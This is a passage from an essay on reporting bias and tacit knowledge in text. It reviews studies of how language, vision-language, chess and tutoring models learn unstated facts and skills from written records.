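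In general, if something happens *N* times and people write about it with probability *m*, it will appear in the text about *N* × *m* times. A reader who estimates the ratio of two values of *N* from the counts alone will be off by the ratio of the two values of *m*. For the soup, that error is a factor of 25, because the two values of *m* are a half and a fiftieth.

How often text mentions an event can be very different from how often it happens. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) collects estimates of how often things happen to people in the United States, including 23,040 breaths a day and one murder in every 229 deaths. That is about 150 billion breaths for each murder, yet "murdered" appears four times as often as "breathed" in Gordon and Van Durme's web text.

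More text of the same kind does not correct this. If ten thousand people make soup, there will be 190 remarks about good soup and 250 about salty soup, so the estimate will still be 57%, and the reader will only be more confident in it. The remarks are still useful to a reader who somehow knows how often people write about each kind of soup. That reader could divide the counts by those rates and recover the true ratio of 950 to 50.

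### Green bananas and larger models

The first neural language models tested for reporting bias were no better overall than phrase counts. Shwartz and Choi compared the scores that three models from 2018 and 2019, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, gave to human actions with how often people perform them. The models were more accurate than phrase counts for some dull activities, such as blinking and eating, but they exaggerated rare events so much that all three were less accurate over the whole list. When the researchers had the largest GPT-2 continue a story in which a man turns on a faucet, one continuation was "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere", though others had water coming out.

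Colour is a cleaner test, because people can say what colour a thing usually is. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) observed that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's digitised books. They asked online workers to rate how often 521 common objects come in each of eleven colours. They divided the objects into those with one typical colour, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that can be any colour, such as shirts.

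Consistent with Grice's maxim, writers named an object's colour least often when it was most obvious. In the book collection, a colour word came directly before about 20% of mentions of any-colour objects, but fewer than 6% of mentions of single-colour objects. Choosing the colour that most often preceded the noun gave the right answer for 43.9% of single-colour objects. RoBERTa was right for 42.9% and GPT-2 for 40.4%, and the models' colour predictions matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgments. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias "inherently limits" training on text alone.

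That conclusion held for the models of the time. A year later, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models, also trained only on text, on the same 521 objects. They gave each model a sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of eleven possible next words. The table shows results for the single-colour objects from four sizes of GPT-3, each given five worked examples before the question. The last two columns are rank correlations multiplied by 100, so higher numbers mean closer agreement.

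| GPT-3 version | Parameters (estimated) | Correct colour | Agreement with people | Agreement with phrase counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million | 19.7% | 21.7 | 42.3 |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 32.3% | 35.0 | 50.3 |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 53.5% | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 82.3% | 59.9 | 53.3 |

Larger versions reproduce the phrase counts more closely, up to a point. The largest version agrees with the counts slightly less than the next largest does, but agrees with people much more. Google's PaLM improved similarly across three sizes, from 53.0% to 73.2% to 80.8%. Liu and colleagues examined ten of the largest PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, in which it gave red as the color of picnic baskets. The rest came from ambiguous questions or from how Paik's team built the dataset.

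The largest PaLM scored much lower without the worked examples, at 53.0%, so a test that only asks the question can underestimate what a model has learned.

Liu and colleagues note that models within one family generally learn from the same text, although OpenAI was less open about this for GPT-3. If so, most of the improvement came from larger models learning more from the same text. The smaller models' failure was therefore poor evidence that the usual colour of a banana was missing from the corpus.

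### What the larger models could be using

Paik's team may have missed some obvious facts that were in print, because it counted only phrases of two or three words in which the colour came just before the object. "Bananas turn yellow as they ripen" would not have counted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models may simply be better at remembering longer passages that state the typical colour. They also suggest that a model could learn how people use words like "most", which rarely appear in descriptions of green bananas.

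Writers also reveal much of what they leave unstated while discussing something else. Gordon and Van Durme list several ways this happens. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses often do. Someone who writes that a tree had no branches implies that trees usually have them. Even a report of something unusual thus carries information about what is usual, and a reader might go further and treat omissions as evidence.

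This sort of evidence is harder to use than it looks. Shwartz and Choi tried to improve their models' guesses about causes and effects by adding sentences with "but" and "yet", and the guesses usually got worse. The models often detected that two things were related but missed the "not". They could therefore rate it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet his eyes did not water, even though having no onions is a reason for his eyes to stay dry.

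A third source of information is spread across many sentences, none of which contains it alone. In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, Van Paridon and Lupyan studied associations such as red with hot and blue with cold, which people blind from birth largely share with sighted people. They trained a word embedding on a collection of American fiction. A word embedding is a simple program that gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The lists for the colour words partly predicted how both blind and sighted people rated the colours.

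Van Paridon and Lupyan deleted sentences from the corpus and retrained the program to find out where it had learned this. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the adjectives made no measurable difference. They then asked a hundred students for a word that links each colour with each adjective, such as "banana" for yellow and ripe, and removed the sentences containing the most common answers. This took out 31% of the corpus and weakened the predictions substantially. Removing sentences that contained close neighbours of the colour words and adjectives took out 80% of the corpus but weakened the predictions less, so the loss of text cannot fully explain the effect.

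The researchers also recorded which sentences did most to move "blue" towards "cold". Each of the top thousand contained "blue", "cold" or "hot", but very few contained more than one of them. One of the thousand was about cold seaside air that smelled of fish and pine. It didn't mention a colour, but other sentences presumably connect the seaside with blue.

Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, found the same indirect route and reported that embeddings trained on fiction predicted people's associations better than GPT-4 did. These experiments show that a text can contain an association that nobody wrote down in it. They do not show how PaLM got its answers, because a word embedding is a far simpler program than PaLM and "blue is cold" is looser knowledge than "bananas are yellow". Newer models are less help with this question. *Large Language Models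 Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that GPT-4's ratings correlate strongly with people's, but GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text.

### What captions leave out

Colour may be an easy case, because people often name colours. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. It covers four kinds of information that people mention much less when they caption pictures: position, number, time and negation (what is *not* in the picture or not true of it).

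Grice's maxims may explain why caption writers leave out relative positions, exact counts, what happens next and what is absent. Writing "a cat left of a dog" implies that the arrangement matters, which it probably doesn't, and leaves it unclear whose left is meant. Counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats", and few readers care about the number. Nobody captioning a photograph of a boy throwing a ball adds that the ball will come down, or that the picture contains no parrots.

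To measure the effect, Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of captions for words such as "left of", "before" and "not". They checked samples by hand, because a phrase like "jeans under $25" doesn't describe position. One collection was LAION, which contains billions of web images with their accompanying text. It is the training data for OpenCLIP, a family of openly trained models that learn to match captions to images. The researchers also tested OpenCLIP models of five sizes on multiple-choice questions about each kind of information.

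| Kind of information | Estimated share of LAION captions | OpenCLIP scores | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |
| Time | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |
| Number | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions. The models scored worse than guessing on negation because they ignored the word "not". Given a red cup and four captions of the form "the cup is not X", they tended to choose "the cup is not red".

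Kamath and colleagues also compared 32 versions of the models, trained on between 80 million and two billion captions. Larger models and more captions did not improve performance on position or time, and improved it very little on negation. Counting did improve, but the trend implied that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help.

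This is what we would expect from the soup example, but the paper goes too far in saying the result proves that scale cannot solve the problem. It concedes elsewhere that such trends can fail at much larger scales. The colour studies also give reason for caution. Researchers had concluded that size did not help with visual properties before anyone tested models as large as PaLM, and the OpenCLIP models are small compared with PaLM.

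Scarce data may not be the only cause. A model that only has to match captions to images can usually do so from the main objects, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this lets it ignore finer details even when a caption includes them. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether problems with negation come from thin training data, limited attention capacity or something else.

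The newest closed models in the study date from 2024, and most of them could already tell left from right. GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored above 90% on position, but between 22% and 65% on negation. Tests of more recent models use different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. In *Humanoid Whole-Body Manipulation via Active Spatial Brain and Generalizable Action Cerebellum* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.8% and GPT-5.1 scored 94.1% at working out where images belonged on a grid. When generating a route for a robot, Gemini proposed an appropriate one 65% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 30% of the time.

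In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50% on a test of spatial imagery where people score about 79%. In *Same Space or Not*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a test that shows four views of a room and asks which one does not fit with the others. People got 83.3% right, GPT-6 Astra Pro 39.7% and Claude Fable 5 19.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Astra Pro was right 92% of the time when two objects had changed places, but 7% of the time when one object had been rotated.

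The leading models now have little difficulty with the coarse spatial relations that captions omit, but they still have difficulty with finer spatial judgments. This does not show that scale produced the improvement, because the companies do not publish their training data and may have paid people to write down what ordinary captions leave out.

### Asking for what was missing

Paying people to write it down does work. Kamath and colleagues took 100 photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, and had online workers caption them under four sets of instructions. The first was COCO's own. The next two came from the makers of the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo datasets, who had asked for the number and position of objects. The researchers wrote the fourth set themselves and asked for all four kinds of information. This is how many of the 100 captions truly contained each kind under each set of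 instructions:

| Kind of information | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Asking for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

COCO's workers were told not to describe what might have happened before or afterwards, so its figure for time doesn't fairly represent what people write without that restriction. But the figures under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions are just as low.

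The workers could see what was missing from a photograph and guess what had happened just before it, and they could put both into words once someone asked. Kamath and colleagues reason that if these things had been hard to express, new instructions would not have brought them out. In the terms used earlier, the knowledge was unstated but not unstatable. This doesn't hold for some parts of a practice, such as the cook's sense of how salty the soup should taste.

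People also had to be asked specifically for the information they left out. When Kamath and colleagues used COCO's instructions but required at least 50 words per caption, mentions of position and number roughly doubled, but negation and time did not appear at all. The length requirement produced more of what people would have written anyway. Similarly, interviewers had recovered the steps surgeons left out by asking about each one.

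Model-written captions are less reliable. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text under instructions to include numbers and positions, but many of these statements were false, such as "left of" where the picture showed "right of".

There is some evidence that models do better once the information is in writing. Kamath and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 further training on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to only 50.7%. On Cao and colleagues' puzzle about rooms, a small open model's score rose from 21.9% to 33.3% after training on correct answers alone, and to 41.8% when the training also included written explanations of why each answer was right. Both models still scored far below humans.

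All of this concerns captions, which are an unusual kind of writing. A caption writer often doesn't know who will read the caption or why, and the picture already conveys most of the information. Novels, witness statements and directions to the station are full of "before", "after", "behind" and "not", because their readers can't see the scene and the order of events matters. The 0.1% figure for position is therefore very weak evidence of how often a language model meets such words in ordinary prose.

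Negation would remain a problem even with very willing writers, because the list of things a picture does not contain is endless. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, remark that noting the absence of a basketball is correct but trivial. They built a collection of 12,118 captions that mention only absences that matter for safety. One describes a man using an angle grinder that has no guard, without a face shield or a nearby fire extinguisher. These absences are easy to describe, but the writer first has to know what should be there.

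## Writing that shows a skill at work

The main reply to the view that text contains only abridgments is that some texts are records of performance. A letter of apology, even a poor one, is itself an apology and not a shortened version of one, whereas a surgeon's explanation only refers to the operation.

Most texts describe one thing while exercising skill at another.

| Text | What it describes | What it is a record of |
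|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | Making soup | Writing recipes |
| Minutes of a meeting | The meeting | Taking minutes |
| E-mails about a used car | The car and its price | Bargaining |
| Commentary on a chess game | Why the players moved as they did | Explaining chess |
| List of the moves in a chess game | Which piece went where | Playing chess |

Whether a corpus contains know-how depends on the skill and on whether people used it in writing. The minutes of a committee meeting may note that the chairman calmed the treasurer down without recording what he said. If he had done so by e-mail, his messages would contain the exact words he used.

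### Grammar

Grammar is the clearest case, because writers use it in every sentence and few of them can state its rules. People who grew up speaking English write "a big red pot", not "a red big pot". They write "I made soup yesterday" and reject "I have made soup yesterday", though most could not explain that English does not combine the present perfect with words that name a finished time. Someone who learned English at school can often recite that rule but may still make the mistake.

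Collins gave forming acceptable phrases as his example of something people do without knowing how. Linguists have nevertheless described much of this skill in words. The fullest grammars of English run to well over a thousand pages, though linguists still argue about sentences that these books do not settle. Much of grammar, then, could be put into words but had not been, and the same may or may not be true of the rest.

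Base models must have learned grammar mostly from sentences that use it without mentioning it, because grammar books are a tiny share of the training corpus and leave out many of the rules. For grammar at least, then, text contains more than what people have managed to state explicitly.

But grammar is unusually easy to learn from text. Apart from intonation, nearly everything that matters to the grammar of a sentence is on the page. The corpus also contains billions of examples, most of them correct. No record of bargaining is nearly as large, and the e-mails about the car may leave out what mattered most, such as how badly the seller needed the money.

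### Judgment in the manner of speaking

Oakeshott thought that words could convey more than they state. In "Learning and Teaching", where he called judgment unspecifiable, he divided what a teacher passes on into information and judgment. Information can go into a textbook, but judgment cannot be taught in a separate lesson, so pupils pick it up from the teacher's example and from how she conveys the information, including her tone of voice, gestures and asides. Oakeshott wanted pupils to learn to detect "the individual intelligence which is at work in every utterance" (quoted in The Spectator, 1989). He thought that anyone who misses a man's style has missed "three-quarters of the meaning" of what the man says and does.

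Writing preserves an author's asides and style, though not gestures. Without stating rules for weighing evidence, a historian shows judgment by where she writes "perhaps", which witness she quotes at length, and which she dismisses in a line. If Oakeshott was right about how judgment spreads, someone who reads enough good history might acquire some of it from historians who never formulated such rules. Text would then convey practical as well as technical knowledge.

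His own example suggests the opposite. He said he first recognised patience, accuracy, economy, elegance and style in a sergeant who taught him gymnastics, because of what the sergeant was like rather than anything the sergeant said. Only afterwards could he see them in literature and argument. Perhaps a reader who has never met these qualities in a person cannot find them in a book. Researchers could test this with a language model, which has never met anyone, provided they choose a skill they can measure.

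### Chess from lists of moves

Oakeshott listed chess among the things a pupil learns beside a master, and chess players have long had numerical ratings. A written game might begin "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which means that White moved a pawn to the square e4, Black moved a pawn to e5 and White moved a knight to f3. The list of moves contains no rules, diagrams or reasons.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small models on 16 million such lists from Lichess, a free chess website. The models predicted one character at a time and started with no information about chess. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It won 64% of its games against the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program, which Karvonen puts at roughly 1300 on the Elo scale of playing strength. It was weaker than the average player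 in its training games, who was rated 1690. Memorised games do not explain its play, because every game in a sample of 100 had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

Karvonen then looked for the board inside the larger model. He fitted a simple formula to predict what stands on each square from the model's internal numbers. It was right for 99.6% of squares, against about 75% when he applied the same method to an untrained model. To check whether the model used this information, he altered the internal numbers to delete a piece, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The model's next moves were then legal on the altered board 92% of the time. Without the alteration, only 41% of its moves would have been legal there, and most of the illegal ones involved the missing piece.

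The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill. From its internal numbers, Karvonen could tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, although the lists contained no ratings. Estimating skill helps the model predict moves, since a weak player and a strong one will probably move differently in the same position. Oakeshott wanted pupils to notice the intelligence behind an utterance as well as its content, and the model does a crude version of this.

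This ability may explain why the larger model's win rate fell from about 70% to 17% when games began with twenty random moves. Karvonen suggests that the model treated the random moves as weak play and continued at that level. When he adjusted its internal numbers towards those typical of strong players' games, the win rate from these positions rose to 43%. *Playing Dumb* (2026) reports similar evidence from Maia-2, which predicts human moves from the board position rather than from a list of moves. Its internal numbers represented 172 chess concepts about equally well whether it was imitating strong or weak players. A model trained on both good and bad performances may therefore have more skill than it shows, so a base model's poor performance doesn't prove that it lacks the skill.

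### Models that outplay their teachers

A model trained to imitate chess games can sometimes play better than any of the players in them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on Lichess games in which no player's rating exceeded a limit. The models trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, but the model trained with a limit of 1500 did not surpass it.

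The explanation lies in how a model chooses a move. It gives each possible move a probability, and if it picks moves in proportion to these probabilities, it imitates the players, including their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, such a model cannot do better than the best player it learned from, because its expected score is the average of theirs. But developers can make the most likely move even more likely by lowering a setting called *temperature*, written τ. The usual formula replaces each probability *p* with *p*^(1/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

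Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest split evenly among three different blunders. The model gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, to 0.16 for the best move and 0.04 for each blunder, so the best move's share rises to 0.16/0.28, or 57%. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, which here is the best one because the players who blunder do so in different ways. If all 60% had made the same blunder, the model would play that blunder almost every time at temperatures near zero.

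The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 picked Stockfish's preferred move 22.6% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 29.6% of the time near zero. Lowering the temperature improved its chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per move, but in some positions the gain was more than five, and Zhang and colleagues think these positions decided games. They attribute the 1500 model's failure to its training games, in which moves varied less from player to player.

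So a collection of records can contain better play than any of the people who produced it could manage. This supports the earlier suggestion that a million cooks might together supply what no single cook could. But Zhang and colleagues note that their models removed errors and did not show new abstract reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that a model can outdo its sources by learning from each expert in her own speciality, if experts mostly produce work in the fields they are good at. It is easier to tell who is skilled in chess, which has ratings, than on a cookery forum, where many people who cannot cook give confident advice.

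### How far the chess skill goes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tried to make chess models break the rules. They trained 24 models, some of them on Karvonen's games, and built opponents that always move legally but choose moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. None of the 24 models always played legally. Even an opponent that moved at random provoked an illegal move in 11% of attempts against a model trained to predict the 16 million human games, and in 67% of attempts against a similar model trained on ten million randomly generated games.

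Balogh and Jelasity also found that the board they could recover from most of the models played no causal part in choosing the next move, which conflicts with Karvonen's result from deleting pieces. They looked for the board in each model's last layer, whereas Karvonen found it most accurately several layers earlier, which may partly explain the disagreement.

*Generalization or Memorization* (2026) takes a more sceptical view. Its small model, trained only on chess puzzles, beat other chess-trained language models at beginners' puzzles, which the paper treats as evidence that matching patterns can produce high scores without any deeper understanding of the game. But a model does not need deep understanding to have some know-how. It plays sensible moves in positions that nobody has reached before, which is more than a beginner with a rule book can do. A determined opponent can also push it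 into losing track of the pieces, which would rarely happen to an experienced player who could see the board. (The model plays without seeing one.)

Later models trained only to predict moves are much stronger. In *CHSM8* (2026), such a model beat the 1500-limited model from *Transcendence* in 163 games out of 200 and lost 7, though its makers expected a large gap because the other model was trained on weak games. They also trained it further to imitate 14 leading players, one at a time, using each player's moves. Its accuracy in predicting the player's moves rose for 13 of the 14, but never by more than 3.2 percentage points. Strong players probably agree on most moves, so a single move may show little of a player's style. Still, models have so far learned far more of the skill of chess from lists of moves than of the style that Oakeshott thought a pupil would pick up from a master.

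### Tutors' replies and tutors' explanations

Chess notation records everything that happens on the board, and the rules determine who has won. Teaching arithmetic to a child is closer than chess to the practices Oakeshott had in mind. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, by researchers at the University of Minnesota, compares experts' accounts of this teaching skill with records of the skill in use.

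The material came from an earlier project, whose researchers had collected 700 fragments of maths lessons with children in grades one to five. Each fragment ends with a pupil's mistake and an inexperienced tutor's reply. In one, the pupil is asked how many cookies Mike has left if he has four and eats three, and answers ten. The tutor calls this a good try and awards a point. The researchers asked experienced teachers how they would have replied, and one suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

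The same project also produced an explicit account of the skill. The researchers used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. The account lists about ten options each for the strategy and the intention, such as giving a hint or encouraging the pupil.

The Minnesota researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write its own guidance on how expert teachers think when they respond to a mistake. It wrote one version without any examples, a second using 320 of the exchanges, including both the novice's and the expert's reply to each mistake, and a third using the same exchanges but limited to three steps, as in the experts' account. The researchers then had GPT-4o use each version to reply to 122 new mistakes, and had people who had never tutored maths use it to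 reply to five mistakes each. About 90 people received each version, and another 99 received no guidance. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and its own replies also for sounding human.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points behind experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Experts' own account | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, no exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
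| GPT-4o, 320 exchanges | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o, 320 exchanges, three steps only | 0.62 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o's guidance only matched the experts' account when it was written without the exchanges, but with them it beat that account by 0.246 points and brought novices about half a point closer to the experts. The novices' average was then slightly above the experts', but the margin of error is too wide to call the two equal. GPT-4o wrote the guidance in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the exchanges and not from its fluency. Guidance based on one to three exchanges gave unstable results, and adding more helped until the scores levelled off.

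### What the exchanges supplied

The scoring is one reason to be cautious about this result. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (correlations of 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness). But the published differences imply that GPT-4o's unguided replies scored within about 0.04 points of the experts' own. Either GPT-4o was already an expert tutor or the scores measure something other than expert tutoring, and nobody measured whether children learned more.

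The guidance drawn from the exchanges improved on the experts' account mostly in tone. GPT-4o's replies gained 0.448 points for caring and 0.119 for sounding human, while the gain of 0.170 for usefulness was not statistically significant. Novices' replies also became more caring but not clearly more useful. The guidance has an early step in which the tutor acknowledges the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies in that condition opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' account also includes encouragement, but only as one of many options, so some of the benefit may have come from turning an option into an instruction that a novice can easily follow.

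General advice on tutoring did about as well overall as the guidance based on the exchanges. The researchers gave GPT-4o tips for correcting students in any subject, taken from two American colleges' websites, and found no significant difference. Replies based on these tips scored 0.4 to 0.6 points lower for usefulness, but made up for it by scoring as high or higher for caring and for sounding human. The exchanges seem to have supplied some knowledge about teaching maths that the general tips lacked, and some warmth that the experts' account played down. The study did not test the experts' account and the college tips together, which might have done equally well.

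The experiment's results were less clear with newer models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did all the work, their guidance from the exchanges again beat the experts' account, but it was not significantly better than guidance they wrote without any exchanges. They may have learned more about tutoring from their training data, which may even include the original project. That project came out after GPT-4o's training data ends but before theirs does. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, wrote guidance that did worse than the experts' account even with the exchanges.

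The study describes its result as confirming Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. The result is at least good evidence that people know more than they *do* tell. But the guidance consists of eight ordinary steps stated in words, which an expert could have written down in a few lines. Researchers could test whether the exchanges also contain something that no guidance can express by letting a model consult the exchanges while replying, and comparing it with a model given the best guidance anyone can extract from them.

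### Support chats and the job market

Customer support provides a larger and more practical case. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 agents who answered small businesses' questions about software by text chat. Some received a tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies. Its developers trained it on past chats labelled with how long each took and whether the agent solved the problem. They gave extra weight to chats by top performers, who tend to ask more questions before proposing a solution. According to the paper's 2023 version, top performers also start looking for a solution twice as quickly as the average agent.

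Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents solved 30% more, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool performed as well as those with more than six months' experience and no tool. Some of the improvement came from learning, because agents who had used the tool still did better than before during outages. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors conclude that the tool may have captured and spread the best agents' habits, including some those agents aren't aware of.

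That is plausible, but the chat records were not the only possible source of the gains. The tool also gave agents links to the firm's technical documentation, which consists of explicit explanations. Its further training also rewarded empathy, so some of its politeness may have come from the developers rather than from the chats.

Brynjolfsson has since offered an explanation that seems to conflict with this one. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. One possible reason, they suggest, is that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can teach through textbooks and written procedures,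 but complements the tacit knowledge that comes with practice. In an earlier version, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes, they thought AI might do this "by nature of the model training process".

The kind of text used in training could reconcile the two studies. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the economists' summary of the new results, says that AI seems particularly good at reproducing knowledge already "encoded in text and other digital information". The economists equate this with codified knowledge, but the support chats were text containing a skill that nobody had codified. If AI's ability to learn a skill depends on whether the skill leaves written records, AI should be able to take over tacit knowledge in jobs that people do by typing, but should have more trouble with a mechanic's tacit knowledge.

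The payroll study cannot test this because its measures of codified and tacit knowledge do not account for whether the work leaves a written record. An occupation scores high on codified knowledge if it requires a lot of formal education or involves subjects such as maths and law. It scores high on tacit knowledge if it requires work experience and on-the-job training, or involves activities such as mechanical work, coaching and resolving conflicts. A support agent who calms an angry customer by chat is resolving a conflict, which counts as tacit knowledge even though the whole exchange is saved as text.

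Other possible explanations have nothing to do with text. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them, so experienced workers may have been safe mainly because they already had jobs. The link between codified knowledge and slower hiring of the young is also no longer significant once the researchers account for how many workers in an occupation went to college, although the link between tacit knowledge and job growth for experienced workers remains significant. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call the evidence on this mechanism suggestive and do not claim that AI caused the changes. The support study is better evidence about what a model can learn from records, since its data show what happened when particular workers received the tool.

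### Who supplies the records

Records of skilled work are valuable, and most are private. Companies have years of support chats and client meeting notes, which the Minnesota researchers suggest they could use to train staff. AI developers also pay professionals such as lawyers, doctors and programmers to produce samples of expert work for further training their models.

Work commissioned as an example can differ from work done for its own sake. The teacher who suggested drawing the cookies was answering a researcher's question about a pupil she had never met. She had no lesson to finish and could not find out whether the drawing helped.

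The supply of good records may also shrink as people rely on the tools. In the support study, the best agents increasingly followed the tool's suggestions, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond warn that later versions of the tool may be worse at new problems if the best agents contribute fewer ideas of their own. The agents had little reason to contribute more, since the firm did not pay them for what the tool learned from their chats.

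### What a finished text hides

Most published writing includes only the attempt that worked. A cook may make a soup five times before she writes down the recipe, and readers see only the fifth version. Readers can learn from many such recipes what a good recipe looks like, but they may not learn how to improve a bad one. Scientific articles have the same fault, as physicists discovered when they could not reproduce the Moscow sapphire measurements.

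A complete record of a chess game leaves out the moves that the players considered and rejected. Balogh and Jelasity note that a model trained only to predict the next move in good games cannot distinguish a move that is absent because it is illegal from one that is absent because it is bad. Similarly, a reader of a finished essay cannot see which sentences the author cut, or whether she cut them because they were false or dull.

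Skilled people also avoid many of the difficulties that beginners get into, so their work contains few examples of how to recover. When Karvonen adjusted his larger model towards strong play, it won 72% of its games from the normal starting position. With the same kind of adjustment, it won only 43% after twenty random moves. It may have done worse partly because such positions are rare in real games.

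Some records do include failures. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, and forum threads contain remedies that did not work. The chess games included the losers' moves, the support firm kept the chats in which agents failed to solve the problem, and the tutoring exchanges paired a novice's reply with an expert's reply to the same mistake. Published recipes give only the final version, so a reader would have to infer the cook's earlier attempts from it.

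## How a language model can infer what writers left unstated

Karvonen's chess model learned to estimate the players' skill, which helped it predict their moves. A writer's unstated habits, beliefs and reasoning also affect what she writes next, so a program trained to predict text can improve its predictions by inferring them.

### Stock cubes that nobody mentions

Call the text *X* and its unstated cause *Z*. The probability of the text is then

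*p*(*X*) = Σ_Z *p*(*Z*) *p*(*X* | *Z*)

To find the probability of a text, we multiply how common each possible cause is by how likely that cause is to produce the text, then add up the results.

Suppose half of all cooks make soup with salty stock cubes and half use unsalted stock, but none of them says which. Cooks who use cubes call for a pinch of salt in 80% of their recipes and a spoonful in 20%. Cooks who use unsalted stock do the reverse. Here *Z* is the stock and *X* is what a cook writes about salt. The probability that a cook's first two recipes both call for a pinch is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.34.

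If a cook's recipes were independent of each other, the figure would be 0.25. A model that has read one recipe with a pinch should assign a probability of 0.34/0.5, or 68%, to a pinch in the next, while a model that ignored the cook's habits would assign 50%. After one pinch, the chance that the cook uses stock cubes is 80%, and after two it is 94%.

Keeping track of the cook lowers a model's training loss. Always predicting 50% gives an average loss of 1 bit per recipe, but a model that has read enough of a cook's recipes to infer her stock with near certainty can reduce this to about 0.72 bits. It would learn from these recipes that cooks fall into two groups, but not the word "cube". If someone else has written that a stock cube ruined her soup, this could help the model connect one of the groups with cubes.

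A language model can also infer the writer's whole situation. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, give the example of a text that begins "We swung our swords." The author could be a legendary Viking or somebody reviewing a coffee maker on Reddit, but the Viking is much more likely to have written it, so a good model should assign a higher probability to a continuation about battles than to one about coffee.

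Good predictions do not prove that a model has a separate representation of the cause. In the soup example, a model that just counted pinches and spoonfuls could make the same predictions as one that had worked out the stock. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes a practical version of this problem, involving a variable added to a language model to represent which strategy it was using to solve a problem. Standard training could reproduce the model's usual answers while leaving the variable unused, because the model already produced the right mixture of answers without it. The variable became informative only under a new training objective that concentrated on the points where the choice of strategy mattered most. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it represents a cause, as Karvonen did with his chess model.

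### What follows from having two cats

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen apply this reasoning to *entailment*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", though hardly anyone would write this down. Their proof concerns an ideal language model, which gives every possible text exactly the right probability.

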